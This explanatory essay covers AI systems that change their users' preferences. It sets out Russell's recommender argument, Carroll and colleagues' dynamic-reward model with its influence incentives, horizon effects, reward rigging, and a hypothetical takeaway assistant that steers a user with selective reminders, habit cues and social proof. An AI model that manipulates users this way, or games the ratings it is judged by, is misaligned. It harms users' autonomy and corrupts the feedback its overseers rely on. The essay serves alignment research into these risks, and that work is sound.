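# How AI Can Shape Human Desires, and What That Means for Alignment

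## What it means for an AI to change what people want

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Most of its methods take those wants as given. Researchers find out what a person prefers, then build a system that delivers it. But software that picks videos, answers questions or plans meals also affects what its users come to want. Companies sometimes intend this, but often it is a side effect of training a system towards some other target, such as clicks or good ratings.

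An AI system that has learned what causes people to want things can use that knowledge to steer them. When human approval is the measure of success, the system has already changed the people who judge it, so a high score may mean that it served them well or that it changed what they want.

The best-known statement of the steering problem is in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, looks at the algorithms that select posts for social media users. Companies typically design them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on a post. An algorithm can raise click-through by showing people things they like, but Russell points out that it can also do so by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He writes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case, the user's mind", to maximise its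 own reward. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so making users' views more extreme would raise click-through.

That last step is an empirical premise, and Russell partly concedes a gap in it when he says there may be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on. He also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A 2021 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called his claim "bold and surprising" and asked what supported it. A narrower part of his argument needs no field data. An objective that counts clicks gives the same credit for finding what someone likes as for changing what they like.

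Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, credit Russell's sentence as the origin of their paper. They argue that when people approve of an adaptive system they have used for a while, nobody can tell whether it is doing a good job or has changed their preferences until its work looks good to them.

### Desires, preferences and reward functions

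A desire is a motivational state directed at one thing, with some strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants tea finds her lack of tea unpleasant and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a state a desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts their answers into three groups: desires essentially lead to action, consist in pleasure, or open us to learning from reward. The disagreement matters in practice because an AI system could make a person reach for something more often without making her enjoy it more.

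A preference ranks one option above another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a comparison between desires. Someone who prefers tea to coffee can therefore come to prefer coffee without wanting tea any less, if her desire for coffee grows. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to acquire them. The paper gives the example of someone with racist instincts who wishes to be rid of them.

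Researchers can ask people for their preferences or infer them from behaviour, but both methods are unreliable. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Inferring preferences from behaviour has a deeper problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot determine from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it without making normative assumptions. For example, a woman who orders takeaway every night may love takeaway, or she may want to cook but be bad at acting on it.

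To train an AI system on any of this, engineers need a number. A reward function is a rule that supplies one. It takes the situation *s*, the system's action *a* and the situation that results, *s′*, and returns a score, R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Training then looks for the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total:

R(*s₀*, *a₀*, *s₁*) + R(*s₁*, *a₁*, *s₂*) + R(*s₂*, *a₂*, *s₃*) + …

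It is easy to write a reward rule for chess, such as a point for a win, but hopeless to write one for "be a helpful assistant." Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat.

With reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers don't have to write a reward function by hand. As *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes it, they learn preferences from people's comparisons between alternative responses, then train the AI system to optimise for the learned preferences. Usually, a second model trained to predict which response people will favour serves as the reward function, so the system's target is a prediction of human approval.

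### The static-preference assumption

Every term of that sum uses the same R, so the scoring rule is the same at step 300 as at step 3, although the person whose wants it represents may have spent the steps in between talking to the system. This is the static-preference assumption, that one unchanging reward function describes a person throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find this assumption across existing alignment techniques in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They instead label the reward function with θ, the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects how she evaluates an action), and let θ change. The next section discusses this model.

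People's preferences plainly change, but researchers have assumed otherwise, mostly to make the alignment problem tractable. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, say that researchers did this by treating the human reward function as stable, predefined and exogenous, meaning that it doesn't change, exists before the system is introduced and isn't shaped by the interaction. Under these assumptions, feedback collected in March is still valid in October, and "better aligned" has a definite meaning. This approach is also older than alignment research. Russell calls it the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. Control theory, statistics and much of economics work the same way.

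The assumption of a fixed target survives even in methods that seem to avoid it. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), developers can introduce it either by adopting a particular set of values as a permanent target or by personalising an assistant to the preferences they currently infer for each user. Personalisation fits the assistant to an individual rather than an average person, but still relies on that individual's preferences at one point in time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the criticism to safety proposals such as having AI systems debate each other under human judgement. These proposals change how people oversee or refine the objective, but still treat it as fixed once specified.

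Kanwal and Tran cite decades of psychology research against the assumption. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After choosing between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more, mostly when they were unsure to begin with. Hunger alters how patient they are. This evidence is broad but not equally relevant. The findings on framing and hunger show that preferences vary from moment to moment, but not that a system can change them lastingly. The research on choices comes closer because it shows that an action can affect later evaluations.

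Assuming that people's preferences stay fixed does no harm for many uses. Someone who asks for a translation wants the same thing at the end of the task as at the start. The assumption fails in cases like a hypothetical one from Carroll and colleagues. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A single reward function can't represent the question of which request the assistant should follow. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her health worries satisfied her more than nagging did. The best policy by that measure would be to soothe her, and she would end up eating badly and sincerely content.

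In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the assistant has affected both the reward function (what Alice wants) and the reward signal (her judgement of how well she is getting it). They coined the term "social reward hacking" for when this happens through a relationship, with an AI using social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for short-term reward while harming the user's long-term well-being.

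Russell observes that every experience changes a person's preferences a little and that machines change experiences. A useful machine therefore cannot avoid influencing its user's preferences, so forbidding all influence would not solve the problem.

### Four kinds of influence

It helps to separate four things that a system can do to a person, because ordinary talk of "influence" runs them together.

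**Informing** someone can change what he chooses without changing what he fundamentally wants. If a shopping app tells a man that his usual yoghurt contains twice the sugar he thought, he may switch brands because he already wanted less sugar. Russell describes a related case, preference update, in which someone learns what her own preferences already were. Russell has never tasted durian, which people find either sublime or revolting, and he would have to try it to learn whether he likes it.

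**Exploiting an existing weakness.** The app shows the same man chocolate at eleven at night, when he reliably gives in. It hasn't changed what he wants, but has found the hour when he acts on his worse desire.

If a music app plays jazz at breakfast for a month and its user starts seeking jazz out, the app has changed what she wants. She may be delighted by the change.

**Manipulating the change.** The app also plays her old favourites at slightly degraded quality until they disappoint her, because jazz is cheaper to license. She ends up with the same taste, but if someone asked her why she likes jazz, she would not know that the degraded audio was part of the reason.

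Franklin and colleagues draw on two accounts of what is wrong in that last case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative when it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that hidden influence damages autonomy because a person unaware of it cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Neither account draws a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

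It is easier to tell whether a nudge exploits a person or changes them. Russell remarks that if behaviour persists after the nudge is removed, something in the person has changed, either their preferences or the mental processes that turn preferences into actions. If a late-night advert gets a man to buy chocolate, we can test for such a change by removing the advert and seeing whether he still buys it.

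Franklin and colleagues argue that people's behaviour often comes before their preferences and creates them. If so, designers who steer behaviour will tend to change preferences too, whatever they intend. The argument is a reply to designers who defend steering, as they often do, by saying that it influences only what people do and leaves every option open.

### A causal diagram of preference

Their paper turns this reply into a diagram with four boxes. Behaviour is what a person does. Capability covers physical and psychological skills, including knowledge, attention and willpower. Choice architecture is the whole social and physical environment in which people act. Preference is broader here than the ranking defined above. It covers any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces liking or disliking, including desires and emotional reactions. The arrows run as follows, with kitchen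 examples added.

| Cause | Effect | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Behaviour | Wanting curry leads to making or ordering one |
| Behaviour | Preference | Weeks of ordering curry build a taste for it |
| Capability | Preference | People tend to like what they find easy, so good cooks like cooking more |
| Choice architecture | Preference | A menu on the fridge door keeps takeaway attractive |
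| Capability | Behaviour | Someone who finds sauces hard avoids making them |
| Behaviour | Capability | Practice improves the sauces |
| Choice architecture | Behaviour | A one-tap offer gets an order |
| Behaviour | Choice architecture | Frequent orders fill the phone with more offers |
| Choice architecture | Capability | A well-equipped kitchen teaches more than a bare one |

In the diagram, preferences affect the other boxes only through behaviour, while all three other boxes affect preferences directly. An AI system that selects what someone sees is part of that person's choice architecture, so it can change their preferences directly or by changing their behaviour. Behaviour and preferences can then keep changing each other without further influence from the system. Franklin and colleagues offer the framework as preliminary, and it shows where to look for an effect but not how large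 or fast the effect will be.

Franklin and colleagues' list includes memory, habit and social learning, the three routes that matter most in what follows. It places memory under capability, as a skill. For steering what people want, though, what a person remembers matters more than how well she remembers. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees for 60 seconds, and separately did the same followed by 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. Kahneman's explanation is that people choose based on memory, which keeps the peak and the end of an experience and largely drops its duration.

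Habit counts as a kind of preference here. The behavioural model that Franklin and colleagues build on classes it as automatic motivation, alongside desires and emotional reactions. People form habits mostly by repeating a behaviour until it no longer needs deliberation.

Choice architecture involves social learning because it includes what most people do (descriptive norms) and what most people approve of (injunctive norms). Russell suggests that children may constantly infer the preferences of parents and peers from their behavior, and then adopt those preferences.

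### A cooking assistant that earns money from takeaways

Suppose Ruth installs a cooking assistant because she wants to cook more. It suggests recipes, keeps a log of her meals and can order from restaurants. Its maker earns a commission on each takeaway order and has trained the assistant to maximise orders. The assistant never tells her anything false.

The assistant could influence Ruth by choosing which memories to bring up. At six, as she thinks about dinner, it mentions the risotto she burned in March but not the eleven good dinners she has cooked since. To do this, it needs a record of her meals, how each turned out, and which reminders tend to precede an order. The reminder lowers her opinion of her own cooking, so in the diagram it affects capability, or at least how capable she feels. If she then cooks less, she loses practice and her low opinion becomes accurate.

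Shaping desire through habit takes less intimate data. The assistant needs a cue that recurs daily, such as Ruth's phone joining the home wifi at 6:40 pm, and a record of whether she orders takeaway when offered it then, before she starts cooking. It does not need data on what she thinks of the food. It repeats the offer at that cue for weeks, until coming home is itself enough to make her think of takeaway.

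To influence a user through social learning, an AI must know who her friends are, what they order, and whose choices she tends to follow. It can then tell her that four of them are having Thai tonight and omit the nine who are cooking. Such true statements can convey a descriptive norm, a sense of what her friends do. To convey an injunctive norm, the AI would also need to know what her friends approve of, which order histories do not show.

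An assistant could do all this without a theory of how Ruth's mind works. Carroll and colleagues make this point about recommender systems trained for long-run engagement. The way users' preferences change is part of the system's environment, so training it to maximise reward leads it to model those changes implicitly. An assistant that tried reminders at random and kept the ones that preceded orders would end up reminding Ruth of the burned risotto, without any representation of memory or discouragement. It would "know" a cause of her desire only in the sense of having data that link an action to a later order.

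The same assistant can do all four of the things described above. If Ruth asks what her friends are eating and it gives her the full list, it has informed her. If it makes her an offer on a night when she is exhausted, it exploits a weakness. If she deletes the assistant and still orders four nights a week, something in her has probably changed. If the selective reminders caused that change, it is fair to call them manipulation, because she would have judged differently had she seen the whole log.

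Suppose the maker drops the commission and instead trains the assistant on Ruth's ratings. In month six she gives it five stars, because dinner arrives without effort and she no longer minds not cooking. In month one she would have given the same service one star, because she had installed the assistant in order to cook. A maker who sees only the latest rating cannot distinguish this assistant from one that served her well. Keeping her answers from month one would reveal the change, but it would not show which judgment is right, because Ruth may have since learned, on good evidence, that cooking bores her.

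## Why a system can gain by changing the people who judge it

In month six, Ruth gives her cooking assistant five stars for the same service she would have given one star in month one. Carroll and colleagues built a model that can represent both ratings, which lets us calculate when a system scores higher by changing a user's standards than by meeting them.

### A decision process in which the judge can change

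Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts: the set S of states the world can be in, the set A of actions open to the system, a transition function T and a reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The transition function T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The system maximises its total reward over H steps, its optimisation horizon.

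The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, of Carroll and colleagues adds a fifth part, Θ, the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. To make room for it they change two of the others. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

T(*sₜ₊₁*, θₜ₊₁ | *sₜ*, θₜ, *aₜ*)

The action at step *t* therefore helps determine the judge's cognitive state, θ, at step *t* + 1. The single reward function becomes a family, R(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ), with one function for each cognitive state.

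θ takes in a lot. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if someone ran it on her now. Such methods can't cleanly separate preferences from hunger, mood or mistaken beliefs. A woman who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another may therefore count as having a new reward function. The researchers would generally rather leave such cases out, but they doubt that anyone can do so reliably. A result about θ is a result about everything that moves a person's ratings, and desire is only part of that.

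Once someone has decided what to maximise, θ can go into the ordinary state, leaving one reward function that takes it as an input. Carroll's group proves that any objective for a DR-MDP has an equivalent in an ordinary MDP, where the state includes the whole history and the full score is given as reward at the end. But this conversion doesn't determine which objective to use. A policy that is best by one θ is often bad by another, and then somebody has to decide which θ counts. The group calls a setting normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every θ the person could reach.

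### Influence, compared with doing nothing

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the system takes a "no operation" action at every step. The person may still change, because people do. The probabilities of the different sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under inaction form the baseline, and a policy π influences her if it alters them:

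P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it meets this condition. If even one optimal policy does not change how the person develops, the objective creates no incentive by this definition, although training might still produce a different optimal policy that does influence her.

Under this definition, a system can have an "influence incentive" without intending to influence anyone. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting randomly. The best policy is then as random as possible, and if random actions change people, the objective counts as giving the system an incentive to influence them. Earlier work by Everitt and others used a narrower definition, which covered only cases where the system could gain from control over the person's reward function. The broader definition also covers side effects,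 which can do as much damage.

Choosing the baseline is harder. A video feed that does nothing is a blank screen, but that isn't the comparison people have in mind when they ask how the feed affected its users. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A policy that counts as influence under one baseline might not under another.

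### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. Bob's two selves score the system's actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
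|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from the paper's appendix, which gives them for a mathematically identical example.

To add up the scores, we have to choose whose scores to use. The real-time objective uses the person as he is at each step:

R(*s₀*, *a₀*, *s₁*; θ₀) + R(*s₁*, *a₁*, *s₂*; θ₁) + R(*s₂*, *a₂*, *s₃*; θ₂) + …

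Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this. Their reward at each step is usually a click or some other sign of engagement from the user as they are at that moment.

The first conspiracy video earns −100 because natural Bob scores it. After that, Bob is a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each conspiracy video +100.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it converts him and keeps going |
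|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, converting Bob scores 100H − 200 and inaction scores 10H, so conversion is better from three steps on. Converting him later leaves fewer steps to make up for the score lost in doing so. Inaction is better over one or two steps, although a summary table in the appendix lists influence as optimal in this example at every horizon. Bob rates honestly both before and after conversion, and the system doesn't need to lie to him, so the gain comes entirely from changing how he judges it.

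A defender of the real-time objective could reply that if the converted Bob really is that happy, converting him is the right thing to do. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs score on the same scale, which no reward-learning method guarantees. Natural Bob could protect himself by giving −1,000 instead of −100, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and they could keep escalating indefinitely. This is a good reason not to treat the total as Bob's welfare. The researchers chose the numbers as plausible and didn't measure them, so we can't infer from them how often real users resemble Bob.

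Another of their examples is harder to dismiss because the person's two selves agree. Her initial self gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences her. Her influenced self gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both would rather the system left her alone. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. The real-time objective therefore favours influence against the wishes of both selves, simply because the influenced self gives higher scores. If the maker of Ruth's assistant trains it on star ratings, the assistant could gain in the same way by putting her in a mood to give high ones, whatever she thinks of the food.

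The appendix gives a mathematically identical example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. When tired, she hates the nudge (−100), but when energised, she wants to be nudged (+100), even at times when she is tired. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would welcome Diana's trainer, but a general formula that uses only the numbers must evaluate the two cases the same way. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the DR-MDP, accordingly don't treat influence on preferences as bad in itself.

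Habit can also influence what a person wants. The researchers imagine a robot and a person playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where each soup takes three onions and one plate. A finished soup is worth 25 points. The person's enjoyment of each job also counts, so each onion she delivers adds θ points and each plate adds 1 − θ. Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway towards 1, so if she starts with no interest in onions (θ = 0), θ rises to ½, then ¾, then ⅞.

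A plate lover gets at most 1 extra point per soup from her favourite job, while an onion lover gets 3. Under the real-time objective, the robot therefore gains by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. The gain is only 2 points on a dish worth 25, but that is enough to make blocking her worthwhile. Nobody trained a robot to do this, but the thought experiment shows how a system could create a taste using only an obstacle.

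### Scoring everything by the person's first self

If the trouble comes from letting the changed person keep score, an obvious remedy is to let only the original one do it. The initial-reward objective does this:

R(*s₀*, *a₀*, *s₁*; θ₀) + R(*s₁*, *a₁*, *s₂*; θ₀) + R(*s₂*, *a₂*, *s₃*; θ₀) + …

Developers come close to it when they learn a model of what a person wants, freeze that model, and train a system to maximise the model's score over a long interaction. The system can't raise its score by turning Bob into an easier judge, because the score comes from the frozen model. If Bob starts as his natural self, the best policy is to leave him alone permanently.

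But suppose he starts as a conspiracy theorist. The best policy is then to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he somehow stops wanting them, the frozen model still awards +100 for showing them, so the system pulls him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also give a more everyday example, in which a therapy chatbot learned Charlie's preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging patterns that he would otherwise have come to question. Retraining the model from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because a person whose preferences the system has kept from changing may sincerely ask for more of the same.

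The Overcooked robot's behavior also reverses under this objective. If the player initially cares only about plates, the robot gains by keeping her away from onions, because a single onion might lead her to start caring about them. It would do this even when delivering the onion would raise the score.

Scoring by θ₀ can still reward a system for changing people. The researchers show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it. A life of poetry scores highest by his original standards, so the best policy pushes him into it and keeps him there, even though the poet he becomes rates each step at −10. With other numbers, the example could make him arbitrarily unhappy.

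Each of the two objectives goes wrong in a case where the other leaves the person alone. The system converts natural Bob under real-time scoring and makes Derek a poet under initial scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare six further objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or restricts the system too much.

Real training methods match these formulas only under idealised assumptions. The system's input has to reveal the user's cognitive state, different users in the same state have to change in the same way, and training has to cover the range of people who will later use the system. Without these conditions, a learned reward function blends the judgments of many people in many moods. The researchers argue that such a blend is still one fixed standard, so it can favour influence just as Derek's first self does. That seems right, but the blending makes the direction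 of the influence hard to predict. It also matters who gives the ratings, because when paid annotators rate other people's conversations, the system gains directly by influencing the annotators rather than the users.

### When influence must pay in the long run

Bob's numbers could be a fluke. Carroll and colleagues therefore prove a general result about the real-time objective, their Theorem 1. It applies to what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP, which has these properties:

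- The person has two possible cognitive states, the initial θ₀ and a changed one, θ′.
- Nothing is left to chance: each action has one definite result.
- The system can reach a situation in which a particular action changes the person from θ₀ to θ′, and only that action does so.
- The change is permanent.

The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions. Let r̄(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, when the system follows policy π from state *s* with the person in cognitive state θ. Let *s⁺* be the state of the world just after the influencing action, and let π₀ range over all policies that never change the person. Suppose there is some policy π for which

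r̄(π, *s⁺*, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, *s₀*, θ₀) > ε

where ε is a positive number. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive.

If the changed person would yield a higher long-run average reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, then a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing her. The proof is that getting her to θ′ sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, while the extra reward gained afterwards keeps growing with time and eventually outweighs that loss.

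The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system stops, but it would apply if his conversion were permanent. The converted Bob yields 100 points per step and the natural one at most 10, so the gap is 90. Recovering the one-off loss of 200 points takes 200 ÷ 90, or about 2.2 steps, so influence comes out ahead from step three. With the same loss and a gap of only 0.1, recovery would take 2,000 steps, which a feed that shows someone a hundred items a day would reach in under three weeks.

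So even a small advantage can be enough if the system looks far enough ahead. The most demanding assumption is that the change in the person is permanent. Real people drift back, forget and get bored, so a system might have to keep working to maintain its influence. Bob's case shows that a system can still gain from influence that needs constant upkeep, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also applies whether or not the change is harmful. Someone who learns to love running, and so gives her fitness app better ratings from then on, satisfies the condition just as Bob does.

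### Why a short horizon doesn't solve the problem

Researchers have disagreed about how far ahead a system should look if developers want to prevent manipulation. Some recommend short horizons, and the reasoning above may seem to favor looking only one step ahead. Others recommend long horizons. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these recommendations by separating three effects of the horizon.

One effect of shortening the horizon is to limit what the system can do. Some influence takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or gradually changing her politics. A system that trains on interactions of five steps can't practise a plan that takes ten.

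The horizon also determines whether the system has time to gain more from influencing someone than it loses by doing so. The system can convert Bob at a horizon of one, but it doesn't gain by converting him until the horizon is three.

The remaining effect works the other way, because a long horizon can include later harms that a short one leaves out. Suppose a feed can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response now, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so she responds less well afterwards. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, and so changes her even though it optimizes only for her next click. A system with a longer horizon accounts for her later disappointment and shows her news. But if the length of the interaction is known in advance, the system's best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because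 there are no later responses to worsen.

YouTube explored optimizing recommendations over longer periods, partly to get rid of clickbait, and the researchers report that the test succeeded. They warn that the same change can reward other kinds of influence. A system optimized over weeks has an incentive to avoid clickbait, but it could also learn to encourage compulsive use because compulsive users watch more, so no single time horizon works for every kind of influence.

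A given kind of influence can even benefit a system only at medium horizons. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one per step as the effect wears off. Influence earns more in total over horizons of 6 to 15 steps and less over all others. A developer who tested such a system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would conclude that it had no reason to influence anyone.

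Developers may also not know how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender looked short-sighted because it chose each video separately, but it ranked videos by the watch time they were likely to bring over the whole session. That watch time depended on what the user did next and what the recommender showed her next. The company then collected data on the new choices, retrained the predictor and repeated the process. Carroll and colleagues show that in a simplified version of this loop, with accurate predictions and an unchanging environment, the recommender ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. Real platforms don't meet those conditions exactly. They also re-rank videos to add variety, and nobody has established how much this weakens the effect.

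### Rigging the lesson

A system can also gain without changing the person, by controlling what it learns from them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its objective while acting on it. Because the agent's actions affect what it learns, it may gain by steering its learning toward an objective that is easier to achieve.

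Their running example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and a doctor, so she asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Being a banker is the easier goal to satisfy and yields 10 points, while being a doctor yields 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't alter. Armstrong's group calls such a process uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is then riggable, which means the agent's policy can shift the reward function it expects to end up with.

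Rigging can make an agent do things that are bad by every goal it might have. Suppose that, judged as a banker, the child would score 10 if she asked her father and 9 if she asked her mother. Judged as a doctor, she would score 1 and 0. Asking her father is better by either goal. But asking her mother makes her a banker and asking her father makes her a doctor, so she compares 9 points with 1 and asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward according to all of them.

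The researchers also trained agents by trial and error in a grid of twelve squares, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent at each side. The agents lost 0.1 points for every move. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained agents whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, even if no one asked her.

When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it gave each goal half the weight, so going straight for the money scored 4.9 points by its own count. Measured by the correct goal, it scored −0.1, while the comparison agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the riggable agent went to ask the mother before collecting the money, even though her answer was already certain. This detour lowered its score by 0.4 points. A simple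 learner can therefore find these tricks by itself, at least in a world small enough that each trick takes only a few moves.

Requiring an agent to leave its expected goal unchanged isn't enough to stop it from gaining by manipulating its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white at chess and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it will want its own side to lose. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the swap doesn't count as rigging under the formal test. But the agent gains from it, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

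Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the goal to something the agent can't affect, such as the instructions people would have written if they had never switched it on. People would then have to decide a great deal in advance. The researchers conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Most developers want to be able to make such corrections.

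An agent that can't manipulate its own learning process can still have a reason to manipulate the person teaching it. A reader made this point in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper. Suppose an agent has the permanent goal of making its teacher smile. It can't rig what it learns, because it has nothing left to learn, but it still has a reason to give the teacher a drug that makes him smile. Derek's assistant had the same flaw. An agent can have a reason to change people whether its goal is fixed or flexible.

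Rigging is another way for Ruth's assistant to get five stars. It could learn to ask for a rating only on evenings when the food was good, or an hour after she has eaten, when she is content. Her average rating could then rise without any change in her desires or the service.

### From an incentive to an action

An influence incentive is a property of the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. A real system will learn to act on the incentive only if one of its actions can change how people evaluate things, it tries that action during training, and the later reward reinforces the action. If nothing the system does affects how a person's evaluations develop, no objective gives it an influence incentive. If the benefit arrives three weeks and 2,000 recommendations later, training may not link it to the action that caused it, because so much else happened to the user in between.

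Carroll and colleagues assume that people's reward functions, and the ways people move between them, are already known. They say this strengthens their case, because even a designer with complete knowledge wouldn't know which objective to choose. But the assumption may make influence look easier than it is for deployed systems. A real recommender has to learn from clicks how people change, and the researchers leave open whether today's recommenders find harmful long-term strategies. A system can also influence people without any incentive to, because of a fault in its training or because it found something that works by chance.

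The model also describes one person at a time. When people learn from each other, one user's changed taste becomes part of what her friends see. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies the problem in populations, where it also depends on who is connected to whom.

Researchers have looked for the missing steps by training recommenders on simulated users. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024) describes what happened when Carroll's team trained a language model to earn a thumbs-up.

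## Simulated systems that learn and steer their users

To act on an influence incentive, a system has to learn something about what influences people. Researchers can study how useful that knowledge is by simulating users, because they can check directly whether a simulated user got what she wanted. With real users, they have to infer this from behaviour, which is inconclusive.

### Wants and errors in the same behaviour

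Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. Her reward function R is what she wants. Her planner p turns wants into actions, and contains all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

They then give the observer perfect knowledge of π, so there is nothing more to learn by watching her. Even so, every reward function fits, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour. Take Ruth, who now orders takeaway four nights a week. All of these explanations predict her behaviour perfectly:

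- She wants to cook, but she is tired and impulsive in ways that most people would recognise.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever she wants.
- She wants to do precisely what she does, and does it flawlessly.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, would favour the wrong explanations here. Each of the last three consists of Ruth's policy plus a line or two of code, so almost nothing that predicts her behaviour can be shorter. The first has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to contain thousands of facts like that. Reversing the signs of both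 planner and reward in the sensible account gives another that is about equally simple but has her wanting the opposite.

The researchers prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because human judgements of rationality are complicated and vary a lot between cultures. The argument is persuasive, but even the proven result leaves little reason to prefer the sensible explanation on grounds of simplicity.

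An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These can't be learned just by watching people. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. But an observer who makes such assumptions learns what people want and what mistakes they make at the same time. To conclude from Ruth's orders that she really wants to cook, a system has to work out what stops her, and it would need the same knowledge to sell her more takeaways.

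In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system's uncertainty about what someone wants can give it a reason to change those wants. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is 99% sure that a person's present wants are her real ones, and gives a 1% chance to the theory that any wants she had after being altered would be just as real. Leaving her alone scores 50 on either theory. Altering her leads to behaviour that scores 49.8 by her present wants and 100 by the new ones, because the system chose new wants that are easy to satisfy. The expected score for altering her is 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 50.3, which is higher than the 50 for leaving her alone. If her present behaviour falls short of her own goals, the system has a further reason to override it, since a perfectly rational version of her would score higher.

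### A recommender that knows its users' weaknesses

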